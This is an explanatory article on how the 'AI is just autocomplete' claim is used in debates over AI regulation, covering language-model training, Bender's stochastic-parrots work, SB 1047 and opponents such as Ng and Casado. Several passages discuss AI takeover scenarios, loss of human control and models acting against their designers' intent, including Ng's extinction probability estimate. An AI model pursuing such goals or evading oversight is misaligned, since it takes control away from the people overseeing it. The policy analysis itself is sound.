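# The claim that AI is "just autocomplete" in debates over AI regulation and risk

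## How language models are made and what "autocomplete" says about them

In debates over AI law, the autocomplete claim is that a language model only predicts likely text from statistical patterns and does not understand, reason or pursue goals. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the claim likens them to the phone keyboard feature that suggests the next word as someone types. People on several sides of the debate have made the claim to lawmakers while giving conflicting advice. Some argue that a text predictor needs no special law, others want the law to target the companies that sell it, and others want tight controls on the models themselves.

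Most of the laws fall into two groups. Catastrophic-risk rules bind the developers of the most capable models and are meant to prevent mass casualties, large-scale attacks or loss of human control. Some of them apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold. Harm-focused rules address damage already occurring, such as discrimination, deception, labour abuse, privacy loss and unsafe products. A legislature can pass both, but much of the dispute is about which deserves its attention.

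### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce writing, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Chatbots produce every answer this way.

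The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers show the model enormous amounts of existing text and score its guess at each word against the word that actually comes next, so nobody has to label the text.

Suppose a document contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The model receives the first five words and assigns some probability to "Paris". Its error, which engineers call the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

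loss = −ln p(next token | preceding tokens)

The loss is about 0.105 if the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.303 if it gave "Paris" only 0.1. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Raising the probability of "Paris" from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the loss by about 0.69, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 cuts the loss by only 0.105. An algorithm then works backwards through the model and changes its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. Developers average the loss over all the positions in a batch of text and repeat the adjustment on batch after batch. Dolma, an open collection of English text, contains three trillion tokens.

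The loss measures how well the model predicts what somebody wrote, whether or not it is true. Had the document read "The capital of France is expensive", the same calculation would have penalised the model for its confidence in "Paris". Predicting text can still require knowledge, however. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model must learn some arithmetic to complete "The square root of 4 is", and a fact about literature to name the author of *A Room of One's Own*. It may also learn to associate professors with men from sentences that begin "The professor said that he".

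### What happens after pretraining

*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, describes the condition of a freshly pretrained model as "knowledge without behavior". If asked a question, the model may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Developers first address this with supervised fine-tuning, also known as instruction tuning. They collect instructions paired with good responses and continue training the model on them. Jurafsky and Martin note that the loss is the same as before. The model is still predicting text, but the text now consists of these example responses.

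Reinforcement learning instead scores whole responses written by the model. A person or a program grades each response, and training makes highly graded ones more likely. In one common version, people compare two candidate responses. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a request for help with embezzlement, where the preferred response refuses and the rejected one starts discussing fake expense reports. Other versions don't rely on human preferences. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose final training stage used only problems whose solutions could be checked automatically, so its developers didn't have to train a second model to imitate human graders.

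*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) formally describes pretraining as maximising the log-probability of tokens in a fixed body of text. Reinforcement learning instead maximises the expected reward of text that the model itself generates. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and two of them reach the right answer. Training then raises the probability of the steps in those two, even if no existing document contains either solution. But reinforcement learning depends heavily on earlier training. According to *What Broke & Why*, it can only strengthen attempts that the model already sometimes makes, so if all eight solutions fail, there is nothing to reward.

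Developers have used reinforcement learning to build what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The report gives the example of a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that didn't write out steps answered "a sugar cube" and explained why the answer fitted. A reasoning system listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked them against the clues and answered the coffee bean. According to the report, earlier gains came mainly from larger models and more data, but improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation when models are used.

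The last step, using the model as an agent, need not involve training. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. The model produces a command, perhaps to search the web or run a program. Software executes the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) analyses this loop with the methods engineers use for aircraft and power grids. It distinguishes the steps by which a model emits tokens from the exchanges by which it affects its surroundings and receives something back. In the paper's example, a customer asks for a flight to Boston, the model asks whether morning or afternoon would suit, and the customer's reply becomes part of the input to the next round.

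| Stage | What the model works from | What counts as success | Is this text prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Huge collections of existing text | High probability on the actual next token | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Instructions with good responses | High probability on the given response | Yes, on chosen text |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks and a way to grade attempts | A high grade for the model's own output | Only in how the output is produced |
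| Use as an agent | A goal, tools and the results of earlier actions | A finished task | Only in how the output is produced |

"Autocomplete" can therefore describe either how a model produces text or what its training rewards. The first meaning fits every row, since even an agent booking a flight emits one token at a time. The second fits only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The keyboard comparison also hides a difference of scale. Older predictors called n-gram models usually predicted the next word from the previous five or fewer, while current models can use tens of thousands.

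### The octopus on the telegraph line

The scholarly form of the claim is older than today's chatbots. *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, argued that a system trained only on text has no way, even in principle, to learn what the text means. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Koller works on language technology at Saarland University.

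Bender and Koller defined form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Communicative intent is what a speaker wants to convey or bring about, and it concerns something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open or a date of birth. Meaning is the relation between the two, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) that match expressions with the intents they can evoke, and understanding is recovering *i* from *e*. Because a body of text contains only the expressions, they reasoned that a learner given only text has too little information to learn which intents go with them.

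They made the point with a story in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it predicts B's replies with great accuracy. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

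The octopus manages small talk, because chat about the day only needs to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it repeats something B used to write in reply to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, although all the meaning in the reply comes from A's interpretation. Then a bear attacks A, who begs for a way to make a weapon out of some sticks, and statistics about past conversations are no longer enough. GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the same plea for help.

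A second thought experiment replaced English with the programming language Java. A model would be trained on all the Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, with no record of what any program does when it runs, and then asked to execute a program. Bender and Koller granted that this test would be ridiculous. Their point was that it would be unfair because the training data lacked the knowledge needed to pass.

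They also replied to the objection that enough text would make up the deficit, arguing that people constantly form new intents, so the octopus would have to memorise an infinite number of exchanges. Another objection was that infants seem to pick up language by listening. In response, they cited research in which Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and toddlers learned labels from a person attending to the same object but not from a voice behind a screen. They partly conceded one objection because code on GitHub includes tests that pair inputs with expected outputs, and a learner equipped to recognise those tests would have some access to what programs do.

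Bender and Koller set limits on their thesis that later users of the claim often leave out. They used "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings of text, and wrote that the argument did not cover systems that also learn from photographs, from interaction, or from data that marks how one text relates to another. Their main examples, GPT-2 and Google's BERT, had no reinforcement-learning stage. They urged researchers to stop describing benchmark scores as comprehension, and made no proposal about law.

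### "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

The phrase that reached the public, "stochastic parrots", came a year later in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper was mainly about the cost of building ever larger models, and it considered whether language models could be too big. It was famous before it was presented at a conference in March 2021. Bender's web page on the paper, *Stochastic Parrots*, links to press reports from December 2020 whose headlines tied co-author Timnit Gebru's departure from Google to the paper.

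Bender and colleagues began with the environmental argument. Citing earlier measurements, they compared the roughly 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide an average person accounts for in a year with 284 tonnes for training one model of a type used for translation, including an automated search for its best design. They objected as much to who bears the burden as to its size. People in the Maldives or Sudan suffer the effects of climate change, while companies build the largest models for English and not for the languages spoken there.

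Bender and colleagues next explain why even a very large collection of web text is not a representative sample of humanity. GPT-2's training text came from pages linked on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that between 8.8% and 15% were women or girls. Filters meant to clean the data can make the imbalance worse. The filter for one large collection removed every page that contained any of about 400 listed words, mostly related to sex, so it removed some writing by gay and transgender communities along with the pornography. The paper recommends collecting only as much data as a project has the budget to document.

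Models learn biases from such data, and the paper cited evidence that this had already happened. BERT, for example, associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Bender and colleagues expected generated text to spread these associations to readers and, through the web, into the training data of later models. They also warned that extremists could fill recruitment forums with machine-written posts and that attackers could extract private information from a model. In their most concrete case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation software turned his Arabic "good morning" into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew.

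The claim about understanding connects these worries. Bender and colleagues argued that people cannot help reading intentions into fluent prose. They described a language model as stitching together sequences of words according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). The danger is that readers take the output for the words of someone accountable when no such person exists. The paper addressed law only in a question near its end: "Are there policy approaches that could effectively regulate their use?" Several of its authors have since campaigned for such policies.

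The 2020 paper applied the claim to systems trained on text prediction alone. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), an encyclopedia article, extends it to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as finished products, although the article also discusses the human ratings used in their later training. Bender writes that these systems are at a fundamental level "only manipulating linguistic form". Where others report that a model can reason, Bender offers another hypothesis, that the system is producing likely next words and the people testing it are interpreting them as reasoning. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had responded to the slogan in December 2022 by posting "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u".

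### From a fact about training to a conclusion about law

In policy debates the autocomplete claim usually works as part of an argument with three steps:

1. **Premise about training.** Developers train language models to predict text.
2. **Inference about the model.** A system trained in that way does not understand, reason or have goals.
3. **Conclusion about law.** Lawmakers should therefore do, or refrain from doing, some particular thing.

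The premise is a matter of engineering, and the stages described above show how far it is true of each model. Whether the inference follows is a separate dispute, partly philosophical and partly experimental. The experimental work is largely in interpretability, which studies a model's internal calculations to explain how it produces its outputs. Bender and Koller already knew of early work of this type that had found traces of grammatical structure inside BERT. They accepted the findings but denied that such structure amounted to meaning.

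Reaching a conclusion about law requires another premise, because neither the original premise nor the inference drawn from it is about law. Advocates have added at least three different premises, and each leads to a different conclusion.

One group concludes that governments should leave models unregulated. They argue that a model is a mathematical function fitted to text, with no understanding or aims, so it cannot turn against people. If people misuse it, they say, the law can deal with those users as it deals with anyone who misuses a tool. They assume, without saying so, that only a system with a mind or goals of its own could cause the kind of disaster that catastrophic-risk rules are meant to prevent.

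Bender's writing supports a second conclusion, that the law should hold companies to account for present harm. She adds a moral premise, that if nothing in the machine understands or decides, the people who build, sell and deploy it must be responsible for what it does. The 2026 article treats talk of machine intelligence as a way of hiding that responsibility. One of its examples is Albania, whose prime minister announced in September 2025 that a chatbot named Diella would become a cabinet minister and decide public tenders. Bender thinks officials who accept the output as the decision are shirking a judgment that voters elected them to make.

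The third conclusion is that models need control because they are unpredictable. A system that reproduces patterns without understanding them may also fail to understand an instruction or a safety rule, and its mistakes will be hard to foresee. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long doubted that language models understand what they process, and Bender and Koller quote his 2018 remark that such systems were "still a really long way from truly understanding running prose". Marcus has also called on governments to regulate AI. Amo Alonso and Pavone reach a related position without assuming anything about understanding. They describe a generative model as, at its core, a device for predicting one step ahead, and they observe that current models can act in ways their designers did not intend and cannot prevent. They propose a technical remedy, a controller that monitors the model while it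 runs and corrects it. The legal version of the argument adds the premise that unreliability becomes dangerous in its own right once a system is powerful enough or has access to enough tools.

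## The case against regulating models: they are only mathematics

*Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) describes an AI system that has not left its developer's data centre as "essentially a piece of math". Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and investor, wanted Congress to regulate what people build with AI models rather than the models themselves.

Many opponents of regulating models say that models are "only maths", but most of them are not claiming that AI is just autocomplete. Some may mean that a model has no aims and so cannot turn against anyone. Others may mean that governments have tried to control mathematics before and failed, or that the law already covers what people do with software, so legislators should wait until somebody shows that AI adds a new danger. Only the argument about aims depends on what goes on inside a model, so evidence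 that models understand language would not affect the other two.

### Regulating the blender and not the motor

Ng wrote his statement for the eighth AI Insight Forum, on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer led the series of closed-door forums in the autumn of 2023. In *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023), Axios listed participants including a trade unionist, a venture capitalist and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), Bourgon argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general systems.

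In reply to such fears, Ng compared AI models to electric motors. A powerful blender might have a 2-horsepower motor and an electric car a 100-horsepower one, but either could drive an armed drone or the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. He wrote that it makes sense to regulate weapons and biological products but not motors. A recent White House executive order had used a compute threshold to identify risky models. Ng thought this was like judging a motor by its horsepower, since a small model can also give bad medical advice or control a weapon.

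He still wanted a good deal of regulation. He wanted medical devices to be safe and underwriting software to be fair. He also wanted a product's duties to grow with its number of users, so that a chatbot with 100 million users would have more duties than a research project with 100, and he wanted the law to force large platforms to disclose more about what their products do.

The comparison works best when it takes a lot of engineering to turn the technology into something harmful. A motor does nothing until an engineer designs a machine around it, and an inspector can examine that machine. A chatbot is much closer to a finished product. The same chatbot that tidies up a letter can answer a question about pathogens, and the user only has to type the question. If a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, there may be no company between the model and the user that a rule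 on applications could apply to.

European companies had the same argument over the EU AI Act. In late 2023 Mistral, a Paris developer of open models, lobbied against binding duties on foundation models, the general-purpose systems underneath chatbots and other products. It argued that a product-safety law should apply to products. The final Act still placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Like Ng's motor analogy, Mistral's objection concerned where in the supply chain the law should apply and did not depend on the claim that models lack understanding.

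Ng also tried to put a number on the worst case. He split an AI takeover that ends in human extinction within a century into three steps and multiplied their probabilities:

P(extinction) = P(a leading system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity) × P(no other system exposes or stops it) × P(it gains the means)

Ng put these at less than 1 in 1,000, less than 1 in 100 and less than 1 in 100. The product of these limits is 1 in 10 million per century, or one such event in about a billion years. The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are guesses, and Ng acknowledged that his assumptions were debatable. With 1 in 10 at every step, the result would be 1 in 1,000, which is ten thousand times higher. Each later probability must also be estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened. If the leading developers train their systems in similar ways, whatever made one system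 go wrong may have affected the others too, which would make them poor guards against it.

Ng's reason for the low first figure makes his case awkward to combine with the autocomplete claim, because he was reassured by how much he thought the models understand. He wrote that today's systems are "already smart enough to know" that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm.

### Models without aims

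Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, came closer to the claim at a Senate hearing during the Biden administration. "AI is computer code developed by humans", he said, according to a transcript by Vote Smart, an archive of politicians' statements. "It is not a murderous robot." He added that humans are responsible for where and how they use it.

Cruz was mocking two fears, that AI would build a weapon of mass destruction and that it would become sentient and destroy humanity. His reply deals only with sentience. A tool with no aims of its own can still help a person do harm, which is why governments control explosives. The description "computer code developed by humans" is also only partly accurate for a language model. People write the program that trains it and the software that runs it, but not its weights.

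Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the argument at length in June 2023 in an essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". He described AI as mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and thought it no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He expanded on the essay in The a16z Show's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), where he preferred open markets to regulation and called fears of existential catastrophe misplaced. (The firm abbreviates its name to a16z.)

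Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had a more technical version. He has argued for years that a system that only predicts text cannot plan or model the physical world, and so will not reach human-level intelligence. This argument is about the limits of one design, and LeCun expects other designs to go further. It therefore gives a reason to think that language models are not the dangerous systems, without suggesting that dangerous systems are impossible.

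### "Attempting to regulate math"

Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became the best-known opponent of regulating AI models in the United States. His *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) listed "attempting to regulate math", along with back doors in phones and cryptography, among the policies that had failed every time governments tried them.

The phrase goes back to the fight over encryption in the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of strong encryption software. An encryption method is mathematics that anyone can publish and any computer can run. Officials wanted to control encryption because it worked so well, and nobody thought it had a mind. So this argument is about whether regulation can be enforced, and people can make it whether or not they believe that models reason.

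The history of encryption applies less well to the training of AI models, because training a leading model takes a large data centre full of specialised chips, and governments can find data centres and control chip sales. Casado himself acknowledged that export restrictions on chips had probably done the United States some good. The resemblance to encryption is much closer once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone can copy the file.

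His colleague Anjney Midha made a related argument against thresholds in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024). He compared the computation used in training to the amount of steel in a car, which distinguishes a truck from a sedan but reveals little about what either can do. He also expected any fixed threshold to go out of date, because better algorithms would let developers match today's best models with far less computation and falling prices would let more developers reach the threshold. Midha concluded that it would soon cover many more companies. Falling prices would have that effect, but better algorithms would let capable models fall below the threshold. These are reasons to revise the number regularly, but they don't show that the starting number is useless.

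His interviewer added that the bill's parameters would have made a 1990s Apple computer, the Macintosh G4, a national security threat. This confuses speed with total work. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations over a whole training run. A computer that performs a billion operations a second, roughly the speed Apple advertised for the G4, would need about three billion years to reach that threshold.

### Existing law and the wait for evidence

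Cruz's alternative was to "pause before we regulate". He said that the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already apply to people who use AI, and that Congress should enforce them as written. Enforcing them doesn't require any theory of what a model is. But in the same remarks he objected to the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of a developer, OpenAI, calling it "a clear abuse of authority" because Congress had not authorised that kind of policing.

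Casado gave the most careful version of this argument, based on marginal risk, which he defined as a new class of risk that comes with a new technology and that existing policy cannot handle. The internet created such risks because worms could take down computers their creators never touched, and the countries most reliant on networks became the most vulnerable. In his view, AI had not created any by the end of 2024. He recalled that many people had thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet companies had since run far more powerful models for years with little effect on security. Predictions that faked videos would swing the 2024 presidential election had also proved wrong.

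This is the best argument on this side of the debate, partly because its supporters say what evidence would change their minds. Ng compared asking a chatbot for help with a biological weapon to asking how to win an Olympic medal, where the advice is sound but the medal is still very hard to win. He suggested that the warning sign would be drug companies producing many cures quickly and cheaply, because well-funded laboratories would benefit from AI before terrorists did.

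Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, also wanted better evidence. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar objected to the phrase "God-like AI" and recalled the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and stopping the physics would have been a mistake. But Omaar did not tell senators that models only predict text. Because experts disagree and policymakers cannot tell who is right, Omaar proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), devise tests for it and prepare a plan in case someone built it.

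A practical problem with waiting for evidence is that developers hold most of it. Outsiders can learn what a released model does, but they usually can't see what a company found before release or what it has not released. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, appeared beside Casado at a conference in December 2024 and complained of "a madness about AI regulation", counting 120 federal proposals in a year and 600 more in the states. Yet in a policy paper, she and her co-authors had asked for more transparency about how companies design models and for better monitoring after release, as Brice (2024) reported in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*. Someone who takes the demand for evidence seriously may therefore support some duties on developers, if only to test and report.

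### California's SB 1047

All of these arguments came up in California in 2024, in the debate over State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The state Senate passed it in May, and the Assembly passed an amended version in August. In the June version, as Midha described it, developers had to certify before training that a model would not have hazardous capabilities, and those who misled the new state agency risked prosecution for perjury.

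By August the bill had become milder. Casado, who opposed it, summarised it as requiring developers to report safety measures to the state and making them liable for a catastrophe if they had not followed good practice. Developers also had to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled, as the *Los Angeles Times* noted in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that most of it came down to "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it".

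Andreessen Horowitz campaigned hard against SB 1047. Midha asked readers to call their Assembly members and to post online where legislators would see it. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats with ties to Silicon Valley opposed the bill, as did OpenAI, which wanted any rules to come from Washington. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* listed LeCun and the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li among the critics. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, supported the bill, and Anthropic endorsed it hesitantly.

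Casado set out his objections that August in *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, a podcast interview with his colleague Sriram Krishnan. Most concerned law and business. He said nobody knew how to count the $100 million or whether it included failed runs. He also said that fear of liability would stop companies such as Meta from publishing the models that startups and universities depend on.

But one objection was a version of the autocomplete claim. When Krishnan suggested that a model might design a new neurotoxin, Casado answered that large models can't do novel things like that "because they do basically averaging ..." He said that when someone had announced such a toxin, a colleague of his found that all its components were already highly toxic. Casado argued that a small model with sensitive data and a narrow purpose would be far more dangerous, so a law aimed at large models would punish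 the safer project.

Casado then said that the idea of emergent reasoning in language models had "largely been debunked". Krishnan, who also opposed the bill, doubted that listeners would agree and brought up research on a model that had learned the board game Othello. Casado weakened his claim, saying there was "not strong evidence" for reasoning. He also predicted that progress would level off, as it had with earlier computer technologies, and thought it was already slowing.

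The word "averaging" describes pretraining at best, because reinforcement learning can favour a rare attempt over the typical one. The prediction of a plateau is weaker, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded that models continued to improve after 2024. Casado's point about narrow models is stronger. A specialised biological model could be more dangerous than a chatbot, but that is a reason to regulate both.

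| Objection to SB 1047 | Who made it | Does it depend on how models work? |
|---|---|---|
| Large models average their data and cannot invent weapons | Casado, to Krishnan | Yes |
| Models are neutral tools, "no different than databases" | Midha | Yes, since it denies that a model could act by itself |
| Computation and cost are poor measures of danger | Midha and Casado | Only in part, since it concerns what size reveals |
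| Developers would answer for what other people do with their models | Midha and Casado | No |
| Companies would stop publishing open models | Midha and Casado | No |
| Small firms would face costs that large ones could absorb | Midha | No |
| Nobody has demonstrated a marginal risk | Casado | No |
| Rules should come from the federal government | OpenAI | No |

Midha's remark about databases is similar to Cruz's about computer code. Midha granted that models might let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, but he thought the methods of attack, such as fraudulent emails and faked videos, were the same. He also thought it highly unlikely that a model would "autonomously go rogue". Anyone who accepts both points has a reason to put "zero liability" on developers, as Midha proposed. But if a model gave an attacker a method they could not have used before, the comparison with a database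 would no longer support that conclusion, even if the model had no aims.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 without using the autocomplete claim. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that the bill covered only large and expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised systems went unregulated. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large one.

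Newsom had therefore agreed with the bill's opponents about size but not about waiting. His complaints are also in tension, since he objected that the bill covered both too little and too much. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he wanted an empirical study of where the technology was heading and said he would work with Fei-Fei Li and others on safeguards.

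In December, Casado said that liability for developers had made SB 1047 the worst of the many proposals. Such liability "maybe" made sense for AI, he said, but it would break with 30 to 40 years of software policy. He also thought that a venture capitalist should have a voice in the debate without leading it, but admitted that "in that case I was actually driving the conversation". Brice's report of his remarks does not mention averaging.

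### The "black box" claim

If a model is ordinary software, its makers should be able to explain what it does. Critics often call models "black boxes" because nobody can trace the reasons for their outputs, but Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, told the Insight Forum that recent advances by the AI industry "have now solved this problem". His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had used nearly the same words in a 2023 submission to President Biden, and repeated them to the UK Parliament.

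The firm relied on the claim in its case for open models. Casado compared publishing a model to publishing source code, which thousands of programmers can read line by line to find flaws. The comparison holds only if people can interpret the model's weights. Otherwise, they can run and test a published model but can't see why it behaves as it does.

Interpretability researchers immediately objected to the idea that their work was finished. "Almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false", wrote Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, collects the responses. The site accompanies a book by two members of Bourgon's institute and is hardly neutral, but the admissions it quotes come from the other side. Casado acknowledged under questioning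 that the statement was untrue. John Carmack, a well-known programmer who had signed the submission along with LeCun, said that he "hadn't proofread" it and that it was "clearly incorrect", though he didn't care much about the issue. According to the page, there is no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

Some researchers thought their own field had encouraged the mistake. *EIS XIII*, a post criticizing Anthropic's interpretability research, linked that work to the claim in the policy memo, though a commenter called the criticism unfair to Anthropic's team. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review, offered evidence against the claim. Its many co-authors included researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

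Engineers know how a model works in the sense that they can write down every multiplication it performs, and Casado may have meant this when he told Krishnan in 2024 that "we kind of know how they work". With older software, they know more than the arithmetic. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained what each number in it stood for, because they had put it there for a reason. Nobody can do that for the weights of a language model. This weakens the assurance that rules for ordinary software will be enough, because those rules rely on a manufacturer who can find the fault and explain it. It doesn't show that a model has aims or understands anything.

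### From "only maths" to "super intelligence"

Opponents of regulating AI models never relied on the autocomplete claim alone. Cruz warned of losing to China in the same speech in which he called AI computer code. Casado gave a similar warning to the Insight Forum in 2023, saying that regulation could cost the United States its lead in cybersecurity and "modern warfare". These arguments don't contradict the claim that AI is only a tool, since a tool can be powerful without having any aims. But stressing that AI will decide wars makes it harder to reassure people with that claim.

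Part of the debate then shifted to which level of government should make the rules. OpenAI had already argued in 2024 that the federal government should. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Someone can support a single set of national rules, or no rules, whatever they believe about what models understand.

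The older argument still circulates. In January 2026, Andreessen Horowitz reissued the 2023 conversation between Andreessen and Casado as an episode of The a16z Show, with the case against existential risk unchanged.

President Trump took nearly the reverse position at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. He announced that US government documents would now call the technology "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it "sound fake, and it is not fake" (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He said that it would be bigger than the industrial revolution and that he would not stifle its growth. He also claimed a large lead over China and said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*).

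Trump did not accept that AI's risks were as large as its promise. Before the week of speeches began, leaders of more than 20 countries, not including the United States or China, had called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Trump rejected international control as a "globalist scheme" and likened people who say that AI will kill everyone to those who warn about climate change, as The New Indian Express reported in *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). He conceded that "we have to be careful".

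Cruz had opposed regulation by arguing that AI is only code, whereas Trump opposed it by arguing that AI is immensely powerful. Evidence that models reason would count against Cruz's description of the technology, but Trump could cite it as a reason to build faster. One speech doesn't show that a whole movement has changed its mind, and the reissued podcast suggests that part of it hasn't.

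## The case for rules on companies: no understanding, but real harm

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, wrote that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks to humanity. The first work they cited in support was the 2021 paper on stochastic parrots.

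That paper's authors had argued that language models understand nothing, and they objected to the company they now found themselves in. Within days Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply. They wrote that the harm comes from people and companies that deploy automated systems, and that the pause letter drew attention away from it and towards imaginary "powerful digital minds". They wanted the law to impose four duties:

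- Companies should make it clear when people are looking at machine-made media.
- Companies should document and disclose their training data and the design of their models.
- The businesses that build and deploy these systems should make them safe and answer for what they produce.
- Companies should not exploit the workers who label data and filter output.

They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants at automated borders and artists whose work went into training data.

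The two groups agreed on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. The pause letter also called for watermarks on synthetic media, audits, and liability for harm caused by AI. The groups disagreed about the pause itself and about why rules are needed.

Bender and her co-authors make the autocomplete claim and also demand strict laws. They argue that people trust fluent text more than they should, that describing software as humanlike shifts blame away from its makers, and that companies profit when the public believes their products are powerful minds. Any of these could be true without the others, and some depend more than others on the autocomplete claim.

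### Trusting fluent text

In *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender*, addressed to two subcommittees of the House of Representatives, Bender (2023) repeated the 2021 paper's warning that readers imagine a mind behind fluent prose. She explained that this reflex used to be safe because coherent text always came from a person.

Bender compared ChatGPT to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives a stock answer to any question. Someone who asks it "What should I have for lunch?" may get "Signs point to yes", so people soon learn to ask only yes-or-no questions. In her view, ChatGPT's users similarly word their prompts so that a likely continuation will read as an answer. The comparison describes the user's part well but is misleading about the machine, because a chatbot's answer depends on every word of the question, while the toy's is unrelated to it.

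Better evidence for the reflex comes from ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules. If a user typed "You hate me", ELIZA could reply "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing. But as Bender recounts in her 2026 encyclopedia article, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that he would not see her conversation with it, and psychologists talked excitedly about using it to make therapy more widely available.

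ELIZA showed that the impression of a mind is poor evidence that there is one, but it can't show that a system built in a completely different way has no understanding. To support that claim, Bender has to rely on her argument about training on text alone.

Bender adds that because companies sell very different technologies under the name "AI", a chatbot's fluency also leads people to trust face-matching software, or programs sold as able to identify criminals from photographs. She cites a 2022 survey by Deborah Raji and colleagues of documented failures. Some products were meant to do impossible tasks, some were badly engineered and others broke down in ordinary use. Sellers who exaggerated what a product could do made each of these failures more dangerous.

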